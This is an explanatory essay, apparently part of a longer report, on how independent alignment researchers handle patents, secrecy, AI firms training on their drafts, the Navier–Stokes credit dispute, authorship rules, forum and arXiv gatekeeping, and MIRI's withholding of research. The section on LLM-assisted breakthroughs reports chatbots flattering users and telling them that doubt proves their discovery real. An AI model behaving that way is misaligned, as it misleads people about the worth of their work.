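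A patent can cover a method, and its owner can stop other people from using that method until about 20 years after the filing date, even if they thought of it independently. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, and the application has to explain it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable.

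Ines therefore can't patent the principle that a model should admit what it doesn't know, or the Brier score, which is mathematical and old. She would have to claim the particular steps of rewording questions, comparing the answers and adjusting the model. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data. But later that year, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a US Patent Office panel decided that a Google DeepMind training method was more than an abstract idea because it improved the model itself, teaching it new tasks without worsening its performance on old ones. Ines could make a similar argument, though an examiner might still find her extra step obvious.

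The European Patent Office excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents, and looks for a technical purpose. Making a medical scanner's software more reliable is a technical purpose, but it is less clear that making a general chatbot more honest would count.

If Ines isn't ready for a full application, she can file a US provisional application, which holds her date for twelve months and lapses unless she files a full application in that time. The Patent Office keeps it confidential and doesn't examine it. It holds the date only for what it describes, so a one-page sketch wouldn't cover details she works out later. The filing fee for the smallest applicants was $65 in 2025. A full application can easily cost $10,000 in attorney's fees, a third of Ines's grant.

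If she posts the method on LessWrong before filing a patent application, she has one year to apply in the United States, but she usually loses her chance of a European patent immediately. If she files a good provisional application first, even a day earlier, she can still apply in both places. Showing a private Google Doc to people who have no duty to keep it confidential may also rule out a European patent.

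Publishing does stop anyone who files later from validly patenting her method or an obvious variation on it. An examiner might overlook a forum post, but anyone later sued for infringement could use the post to challenge the patent. The post has to explain the method in detail, since a vague suggestion to make models more consistent wouldn't block a patent on a specific procedure. Other people could still patent a real improvement.

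Keeping her method secret wouldn't give Ines that protection. Since 2013 the United States has generally awarded a patent to the first inventor to file, so a company that independently invented the same method and applied first could get the patent despite her private notes. If the company got the idea from her, she could contest its application only if she had filed her own and could prove the idea came from her.

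A patent is also a poor choice for someone worried about infohazards, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Ines could in theory use her patent to forbid dangerous uses, but AI companies train their models in private, so she might never discover that one was using her method. A patent lawsuit can also cost millions of dollars.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an independent alignment researcher licensing a patented method to an AI company, though some may exist, since licences are usually private. RLHF, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all spread through papers and forum posts that anyone could use. Google holds a US patent on the attention-based design behind most language models, and its competitors have openly built on that design for years. There is much more evidence that researchers fear a company will take their ideas than that any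 of them have tried to stop one with a patent.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the protection ends once the information is public. The law forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but not discovering the secret independently or working it out from a product.

Ines could try to sell her secret, but a company won't know what it is worth until she explains it, and after that the company has it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. A confidentiality agreement can help, though a large company has little reason to sign one with a stranger, especially if its own staff may already be working on something similar. She could instead let the company test a model without revealing how she trained it.

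She should also check that the method is hers to sell. American inventors own their inventions unless they sign them away, which they can do by accident. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university, then signed a confidentiality form at a biotechnology company so that he could learn a technique there. He had only promised to transfer his inventions to Stanford in the future, but the company's form transferred his rights to future inventions immediately, so the company's successor, Roche, kept its claim.

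An alignment researcher who visits a laboratory, or takes a fellowship that provides an office and computing power, might sign a similar agreement. Universities often claim inventions made with their facilities. Some grants require the researcher to publish, which rules out a trade secret. Confidentiality agreements can stop people from publishing their own findings, as the agreements for reporting jailbreaks do.

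Employees have less freedom. California law lets them keep what they invent entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business or research. An engineer at an AI company who studies alignment in the evenings would have trouble showing that an idea from that work is unrelated to the company's business or research.

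### What the makers of AI tools may do with a draft

Ines, like many researchers, discusses unfinished work with an AI system, which means sending it to the system's maker. Whether OpenAI trains on such conversations depends on the type of account. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company doesn't train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the personal default also applies to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that OpenAI excludes material sent through its programming interface from training.

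In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to ask people with personal accounts whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. It said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and normally 30 days if they didn't. The change didn't apply to business customers or the API. Google's 2025 notice for its Gemini app warned people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Companies revise these terms often, so it's worth checking the current version before sharing a sensitive draft.

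An independent researcher probably uses a personal account, which has weaker default protection than the account of an employee at a large firm. Opting out of training doesn't remove what a model has already learned from earlier conversations. It may be that nobody at the company reads a particular draft, and that a model trained on it couldn't reproduce its main idea, but the researcher can't check either.

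### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 this worry became a public quarrel over the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Under the official wording, the problem can be settled in four ways, two of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

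Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent most of a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated in a personal capacity. They used several companies' models and put their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluid flow without viscosity, under a smooth external force. They wanted to make the AI-generated proof readable before releasing it.

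OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of AI agents tried each of the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. It reports that about 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid under a smooth force can blow up. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI says it then contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release and recognise their priority, and offered to show them its prompts and later the proof.

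Buckmaster describes the contact very differently. He had emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, while the agents were still running, to say that he and Alpöge would soon post their work. In calls on 6 September, he says, OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, and only gradually revealed that a team had been guiding it. He reports two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem.

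He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer statement that OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a day later, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including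 through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the pair's earlier drafts, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts.

Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth force. But published work could explain the resemblance. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach in published papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) said OpenAI's solution followed a closely related strategy. The Euler results also differed: OpenAI's agents found a blowup with no outside force. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and has called for an independent investigation.

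Nobody has shown that OpenAI took anything from the drafts, but people outside the company can't rule it out. Both accounts agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Chief executive Sam Altman said, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was wrong about what the pair had solved, but OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on their subject within days. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions.

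The pair kept some of the credit. OpenAI recognised their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the pair posted their own solution in November. But Buckmaster was a professor with a dated record and worldwide press attention.

Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, a second mathematician, has a similar complaint. He had spent months discussing his work with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced a proof in the same area on 1 August. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could look them up. One replied that this hadn't happened. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Thom called that answer dishonest because he thought it covered only direct access to his chats. He had switched off training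 on 29 June, but this didn't affect his earlier chats. He was surprised that the AI had used the same unfashionable approach as he had, but he doesn't claim to have proof that it drew on his chats.

The law would probably have done little for either of them. Nobody can patent a theorem, and copyright covers only the wording of a draft. To bring a trade secret claim, they would have to show that OpenAI had obtained or used the work improperly, which is difficult if a user's account settings allowed training.

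An alignment idea may be somewhat harder to overtake in this way. Agents working on a theorem can use a proof checker to tell when they have succeeded, but they have no such check for honesty. Ines's method falls in between, because her Brier score gives agents a number to aim for. If she announced the score without the method, a company could tell thousands of agents to beat it.

### Who counts as the author

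AI tools also make it harder to say whose idea something was. American courts accept only humans as inventors and authors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor on patent applications and as the author of a picture, and lost in federal appeals courts in 2022 and 2025. The legal scholar So Yeon Kim calls human authorship a longstanding premise of US copyright law that generative AI now unsettles, according to a summary of her article in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026).

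In guidance issued in November 2025, the US Patent Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses AI can be the inventor if they conceived the complete invention. If Ines thought of rewording the questions and had an AI write the code, she would qualify. If she only asked for a way to make models honest and the AI supplied the whole method, she probably wouldn't, though she could still publish the method.

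Mathematicians have argued about this more than alignment researchers have, because AI has changed their work so quickly. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools and try to find the earlier work behind an AI's result, since models often fail to cite it. It also says nobody should use mathematicians' work as training data without their consent. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, but it doesn't bind AI companies.

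OpenAI has credited AI work in more than one way. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that a physics paper in February 2026 listed an OpenAI employee as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. In May, the company signed a major mathematics paper simply "OpenAI". Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes OpenAI's explanation from August that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and what real human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but did not take credit for the arguments. Anthropic put "Claude" on the author line of its own paper on the problem OpenAI had solved in May, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

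Neither company's practice fits the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher. It requires every author to be an identifiable human and doesn't accept groups as authors. The usual reason for such rules is that authors must answer for mistakes, which software can't do.

Computational Complexity suggests that once a company releases a model, it becomes a tool for people outside the company. Someone who uses the model to solve a problem should say what it did, but needn't add the company as a co-author, even if the model needed only a single prompt. On that view, Ines could be the sole author of a paper about her method whether or not she could patent it.

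## What happens when an unknown author claims a breakthrough?

An unknown author can put their name on a paper, but that won't get anyone to read it. Someone working without colleagues needs an expert to say whether an idea is correct and new, but these experts receive far more claims than they have time to read.

A hypothetical example shows why experts skim. Suppose strangers send a group of experts 1,000 claimed breakthroughs a year, of which five are good, and a careful reading takes three hours. Reading everything carefully would take 3,000 hours. If a quick skim throws out 95% of the bad claims and 20% of the good ones, about 54 remain, four of them good, and reading those takes 162 hours. This is a sensible trade-off for everyone except the person whose good claim was thrown out. That person gets no reply, like the roughly 945 people who were wrong, and can't learn anything from the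 silence.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. If Ines tells a stranger that she can cut the cost of training by a third but won't say how, the stranger can't check her claim or distinguish her email from all the others.

### Two authors looking for a reader

In a LessWrong comment, one researcher described spending months on a theory that combined several fields in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. An LLM helped organise the argument. The researcher wrote to experts, got no reply, and guessed that they were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. Posting the ideas publicly might have brought some criticism, but the researcher wouldn't do that "in case they were good".

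The comment doesn't explain whether the worry was theft, harm or something else. In any case, the caution made sense only if the ideas were good, and the researcher couldn't find that out without showing them to somebody. Suppose such an idea has a 2% chance of being good, and somebody would take the credit for a good one 20% of the time. Posting it then carries a 0.4% chance of losing credit for something valuable, while keeping it private carries a 98% chance of spending more months on something that doesn't work. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be very different for the risk of losing credit to justify silence on its own.

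The researcher eventually decided to write the theory up for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it, and called this the only way to get free of the project. The choice was reasonable, since another LessWrong user had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum.

The second author, who was much less shy, posted on LessWrong in 2023 that any solution to the alignment problem would be wildly unpopular there at first, because whoever found it would be unknown on the site. The author offered a formal theory of ethics as a candidate and predicted that people would ignore it until someone of high standing endorsed it.

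One reader replied that a person able to make a major contribution to alignment could probably also make a smaller one that was easier to check. The reader pointed out that Einstein had earned a doctorate at about the time of his great papers and had presented his results in a form that physicists accepted. The author responded by citing a doctorate in computer science, a published paper in complexity theory and several patents. The reader admitted that this was more than expected.

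The request was still fair. A doctorate shows that someone can do careful work, but a small result from the new theory of ethics would have been better evidence that the theory was right. Readers had also struggled to find the theory. The post linked to a newsletter, which linked to an academic website, where one reader couldn't open the paper without logging in. Another reader asked for a single post of under 5,000 words that explained the whole idea without claiming it was correct. The author quickly wrote a short explanation but had to put it on the newsletter because LessWrong was limiting how often the author could post.

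Readers disputed the claim that reputation decides everything. LessWrong doesn't show authors' scores beside their posts, and several people said unpopular arguments do well if presented carefully. The author accepted some of this and agreed to be less provocative. But reputation probably does matter, as it did for citations in structural biology.

### How LLMs changed the claims

People have long sent unsolicited theories to scientists. An LLM makes such a theory much quicker to write and gives it the headings, equations and references of a real paper. It also encourages the author, because RLHF rewards answers that people like, and people often like praise for their ideas.

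*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a researcher writing as eggsyntax, addresses unknown authors who claim a breakthrough. The warning signs it lists include having never published peer-reviewed work in the field and having an LLM confirm the breakthrough after a long conversation. The theory often mixes subjects such as physics, mathematics, AI and consciousness, and uses words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "quantum". The LLM may also have told the claimant that doubting the discovery is a sign that it is real.

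The cybernetics researcher found this post midway through the project, recognised the list with a shock, and felt "crushed and humiliated". The researcher had already wondered whether the AI was misleading, but hadn't known that the experience was common enough to need a warning. The researcher decided that the post probably didn't apply, because the LLM had only organised the reasoning, and carried on with a constant sense of dread.

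It is hard to say how much of the growth in scientific writing comes from LLMs. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* describes a study of more than two million preprints in which LLM use was associated with posting up to 60% more manuscripts, though productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt the tools. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, about twice its monthly rate in 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. AI research was growing rapidly anyway, so LLMs can't account for all of the increase.

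Some of the old shortcuts for judging a paper have also stopped working. A long and varied list of references used to suggest that the author had read widely. ChEnected's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that LLM-assisted papers cite a more diverse range of work, including more books, but that the researchers couldn't tell whether the citations were appropriate. It also mentions a test in which AI legal research tools gave false information or cited sources that didn't support the claim between 17% and 33% of the time.

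In the earlier example, suppose that LLMs triple the number of claims without adding any good ones, and that better prose gets 15% of the bad ones past the skim instead of 5%. The experts then have about 450 papers to read carefully instead of 54, to find the same four good ideas. They will probably respond by skimming more harshly.

An LLM's involvement is still a poor reason to dismiss a claim. The 2025 post says so, and the argument is stronger now that AI models have done much of the work on the Navier–Stokes results of autumn 2026. But those results came from a famous company and from mathematicians already known to experts, so somebody was always going to read them.

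### Checking an idea alone

The post proposes three steps, starting with the easiest. The author first gives a written summary to a leading LLM that has never discussed the idea, ideally from a new account with no memory of earlier chats. In the suggested prompt, the author asks how valid and novel the project is without revealing that it is their own. They should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If it is critical, they should resist taking it back to the LLM they originally discussed the idea with, which will probably explain the criticism away.

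The next step for ideas that survive is an experiment. The author states a specific, measurable hypothesis, publicly records what it predicts, and runs a test that could prove it wrong. The post recommends asking people for feedback only after that, with the shortest possible write-up and links to the data. Saying at length how important the idea is will make scientists less likely to read the write-up.

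How useful the first step is depends on the LLM. One commenter tried the prompt on their own "crank-flavored" essay, which argued that ageing is largely a defence against cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated its novelty as moderate, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty and noted that biologists had studied the idea for decades. The commenter thought Claude came closest to the truth. After trying more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini. One essay is weak evidence, and all three companies have since released newer models, but an author who tried only one of these LLMs could have received anything from high praise to a low novelty score.

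This step also means sending the idea to an AI company, which Ines wants to avoid.

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, called the experimental step the weakest part of the post. Scientists often do good work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example by building instruments, looking for patterns in data or finding a simpler explanation of known results. Steiner worried that the advice set an unrealistic standard and would make the people it was meant to help feel excluded. He preferred to ask whether authors know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. The cybernetics researcher agreed and cited Darwin, whose theory explained existing observations long before anyone could test much of it. He also warned that the post might discourage people with sensible ideas.

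In reply, eggsyntax accepted most of this but kept the advice, arguing that if the post said an idea doesn't always need a testable hypothesis, people who had fooled themselves would assume theirs was the exception. Many of the rejected theories eggsyntax had read were too vague to predict anything, and some added quantities with different units.

Both are probably right about different readers. The advice suits Ines because others can check whether her training method saves money on a second model. It works much less well for purely conceptual arguments about alignment, which independent researchers write a lot of. For those arguments, Steiner's question about the state of the field is more useful, and an author can start on it alone by asking an LLM to find earlier work on the same problem instead of asking whether the idea is new.

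### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it appears. Since 2023 they have also published what they reject, usually with a reason, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains. Standard reasons include ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, muddled reasoning, and an introduction that doesn't make the main point clear. For posts about AI the moderators set "a pretty high bar", because so many newcomers want to write about it. Authors can appeal by messaging the moderators, or complain in a public thread.

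The moderators argued that this should make newcomers bolder, since the worst outcome is private feedback instead of public downvotes. Rejection is not entirely private, however, because rejected posts go on a public list. The list lets outsiders check the moderators' judgement, a check that authors don't get when a journal rejects them. One user who looked through it came away with more respect for the moderators.

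LessWrong's rules on AI text are stricter for newcomers than for everyone else. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users may use it, but a 2026 update, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires them to put it in a labelled block that names the model. This includes LLM text that a person edited and human text that an LLM substantially rewrote. Light corrections need no label, and neither do facts and arguments that an author developed with an LLM's help and then wrote up personally. Software scans each post and rejects it if too much unlabelled text looks machine-written.

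The moderators reason that readers treat a post as testimony. If an author writes "I was surprised by this result", readers assume that a person was surprised, and they can ask why. But an LLM may have added the phrase because it sounded natural, and the author may not have noticed.

Newcomers may also have trouble if an LLM helped with the thinking. One automated rejection notice lists three conditions: the author wrote the post without an LLM, didn't chat extensively with one to generate the ideas, and isn't writing about AI consciousness or new interpretations of physics. Another tells rejected authors that LessWrong most likely won't accept their work on philosophy, physics or AI if they develop their ideas on those subjects in long conversations with LLMs. The cybernetics researcher would have had difficulty with either notice.

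Only partial counts of rejections are available. A moderator said that LessWrong receives about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to a partial list of 12 from the previous 12 hours. At that rate, the site would reject about 340 in a month like February 2026, when a user counted 507 accepted posts. The same user found that moderators had manually given AI writing as a reason for rejection only about 12 times in six months. Software made nearly all the other rejections for AI writing.

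The moderator also said that skimming and rejecting these posts takes 5 to 15 minutes a day. That is 25 to 75 seconds per post, which is enough time to recognise a familiar style but not to find a good idea late in a long post.

The EA Forum allows AI-written posts but labels them. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had barely used it added needless warnings, and others claimed to have heavily edited text they had hardly changed. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has used a commercial detector called Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label on their drafts and can dispute it. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. They can also move poor posts off the front page.

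Labels haven't satisfied everyone. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly long ones from brand-new accounts, and wanted the forum to delete those that the detector flagged. The reader had been trying to give newcomers a chance, but found that AI posts made them hard to notice.

### arXiv

On 21 January 2026, arXiv tightened its endorsement rule. Until then, an email address at a university or another reputable institution was enough for a first submission (Library Learning Space, 2026). First-time authors now need an established arXiv author in their field to vouch for them. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions.

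The rule removed a shortcut that Ines could never use, since she has no institutional address. It may still make it harder for her to get an endorsement, because newcomers at universities now have to ask the same established authors. Some automatic endorsements remain, but *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guidance for mathematicians, requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper with a co-author. An independent mathematician who has already co-written an arXiv paper would still need to find an endorser.

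arXiv has also stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. TechYes quotes its complaint that many recent submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". This rule could matter more to alignment researchers than the one on endorsement. A paper arguing that some approach to alignment will fail, with no experiment or theorem, may well count as a position paper. Its author would have to get through peer review first, and would lose the quick public date that makes a preprint useful.

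In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who don't check what an LLM has written for them. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Dietterich explained that if authors clearly haven't checked the output, "we can’t trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says in CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence has to be "incontrovertible". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers.

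There seems to be no public count of these bans. The Next Web points out that the rule will catch people who haven't read their own papers, but not those who use an LLM to produce fluent, plausible nonsense. The rule therefore does little to help an expert find the rare good paper by a stranger. It mainly gives Ines a reason to check every reference, because she has no institution to fall back on if arXiv bans her.

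### Who the rules keep out

The best argument for all these rules is that an LLM can now write a long post in a minute, while a person still needs an hour to find out that it has no substance. Before LLMs, a long post took much longer to write than to read, so its length was some evidence that the author had thought about it. If a forum lets everything through, experienced readers leave, and newcomers with good ideas lose them as an audience.

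Most checks on a claimed breakthrough assess the author or the prose, because those are quicker to judge than the idea. arXiv's guidance describes endorsement as a way to verify that contributors belong to the scientific community, which an outsider can't easily show. Finding an endorser is much harder for someone who knows nobody in the field than for a doctoral student with a supervisor.

In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes trying to change arXiv's endorsement requirement. In January the researcher wrote to arXiv that the requirement put some groups at an unfair disadvantage, and proposed that arXiv accept provisional submissions and have its own staff review them. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side's account, but it identifies a real weakness in arXiv's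 process, which asks outsiders for a personal contact and offers little to those who have none.

Detectors also make mistakes. One LessWrong user reported that the site had rejected a post as AI-written when no AI had been involved, and asked what style to avoid. An LLM could correct the English of people who write in a second language, but using one might also get their work rejected. On the EA Forum, a member of six years who works more than 60 hours a week said they often had to choose between writing with an LLM and not writing at all. Hostility to AI text had already put them off posting some ideas.

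Established researchers have an easier time when a rule doesn't fit. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the new LessWrong policy seemed to cover several of his widely read posts, which he had dictated and then had an LLM tidy up. Moderators found that the detector scored the posts at zero and assured him that they were fine. An unknown author who works the same way might also pass the detector, but is much less likely to get a personal answer beforehand. The moderators said that experienced users also misjudge how much of a text is their own, which gives them some reason to distrust everyone.

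Another LessWrong user thought the policy would drive away people who use LLMs to do good alignment research, because they would have to produce the research and then also persuade people to read something with an AI label. A moderator answered that LLMs couldn't yet do such work without an expert, and that when they could, the big companies would very probably do it first. The moderator made that judgement in early 2026, and it may not hold. It is also little comfort to independent researchers, who want to know whether the site will recognise good work from outside those companies.

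Rejecting an idea without explanation does harm even when the idea is bad. As one EA Forum user argued, people who believe in a wrong theory stay stuck on it if nobody explains the error, and society loses whatever else they might have done. But writing a dozen careful replies a day would be a full-time job.

### Do rejected authors go quiet?

An author who can't get past these checks could keep the idea private or post it somewhere that accepts almost anything. The independent researcher who wrote to arXiv deposited the letter on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives each file a date and a permanent identifier. The 2023 theory of ethics appeared in a newsletter and on a code-sharing site.

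Nobody seems to have measured which of these is more common, or whether the new rules have changed the balance. Individual cases support different answers. The cybernetics researcher was already keeping the theory off public sites for fear that it might be good, so moderators aren't to blame for the secrecy. But silence from experts prolonged it, because the researcher had no evidence of whether the theory was worth protecting.

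An open deposit can show that Ines had her idea by a certain date, but it doesn't bring her readers. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away explained that a personal blog wouldn't do because the whole purpose of posting was to get feedback, and wondered how many others had been rejected in a similar way.

A researcher could study what happens to rejected authors by following a few hundred from LessWrong's public list and counting how many revised their posts, published elsewhere or never posted again. This study would still miss everyone who read the rules and decided not to submit anything.

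## What has withholding cost the research and the researchers?

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its results internal by default, choosing to give up most of the many readers it could have had. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. MIRI wrote down in advance the drawbacks it expected from secrecy, so its later updates can be compared with its predictions.

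### What MIRI expected to pay

MIRI listed five drawbacks of withholding its research. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, because fewer people could try working with MIRI first. Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its ideas, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships.

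It planned to work hard on recruitment and wasn't very worried about the loss to outsiders. It expected to face the other three drawbacks in full. Even so, it predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its research overall.

MIRI continued to attract funding while it withheld research, at least at first. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it had received about $6.4 million so far that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. But MIRI had built its reputation on published work. Open Philanthropy had made it a large grant in 2017 partly because an outside expert admired its paper on logical induction. An independent researcher who works in secret from the start has no published work to show funders.

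Some donors objected later. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one asked for a list of recent projects and their costs, and thought that withholding most of the work was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that the list was missing mainly because MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, and less because of secrecy. MIRI accepted that donors who wanted a specific product should give elsewhere.

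### The closed programme

The secret research that most excited MIRI's leaders began in 2017. They hoped to find a new foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start, without relying on gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment that produces today's models. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but few concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

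Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI didn't list secrecy among the possible causes. Soares also thought the work was going too slowly to finish before powerful AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project, and others moved to new experiments.

The MIRI employee who answered the donor in 2025 called a research push "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been a later effort or the same one slightly misdated.

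MIRI did publish other research during those years. Its favourites from 2020 were Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are Scott Garrabrant's way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when none of your hypotheses is exactly right. MIRI warned that its public work wasn't representative of its research as a whole.

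At least one result from the closed work seems to have gone unpublished. In 2018 Soares mentioned stumbling on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." A forum commenter later noted that it still hadn't appeared. Others working on the problem knew of the solution but couldn't check it or build on it.

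In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over research. It had come to doubt strongly that anyone would solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had also been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger in 2023. One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that research was still what the organization could do best.

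Secrecy may not be to blame for all this, because MIRI had chosen an unusually ambitious problem. MIRI was also just as pessimistic about the alignment work that other people were doing in the open, and none of that work solved the whole problem either. To isolate the effect of secrecy, you would need to compare MIRI with a group that had the same people and ideas but published its work. The record does show that the predicted speed-up wasn't large enough to save the project.

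### Criticism that came too late

A smaller MIRI project shows more directly how secrecy can slow research. From September 2022, Thomas Kwa and a few other junior researchers at MIRI tried to understand how an idealised mind pursues goals. Soares guided them for about four hours a day, one week in six. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) said he was disappointed with the results and thought the team had been "overly cautious" about secrecy.

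The team could decide for itself whether to share its own ideas, but needed Soares's approval to share his. This rule was hard to follow because the project aimed to teach the team to think like Soares. Before telling an outsider anything, the researchers would have needed a long conversation about which insight had come from which earlier idea, so they mostly said nothing. Soares also kept most of his detailed views from the team, because he thought those views were too close to capabilities research and the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

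When Kwa eventually described the work to an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. This is one of the clearest accounts of harm from secrecy in alignment, because Kwa identifies the criticism he missed and how he would have responded to it.

Besides secrecy, the team members blamed their own inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. Peter Barnett thought they had lost months on directions that Soares never considered promising. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and guessed that poor communication alone had made it about twice as slow.

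Kwa suggested that such a team should work in public until it starts getting impressive results, and only then work in private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so there would be some warning. This approach would have given the team criticism when it most needed it. It would not suit someone like Ines, whose method was useful as soon as it worked.

### Jessica Taylor's account

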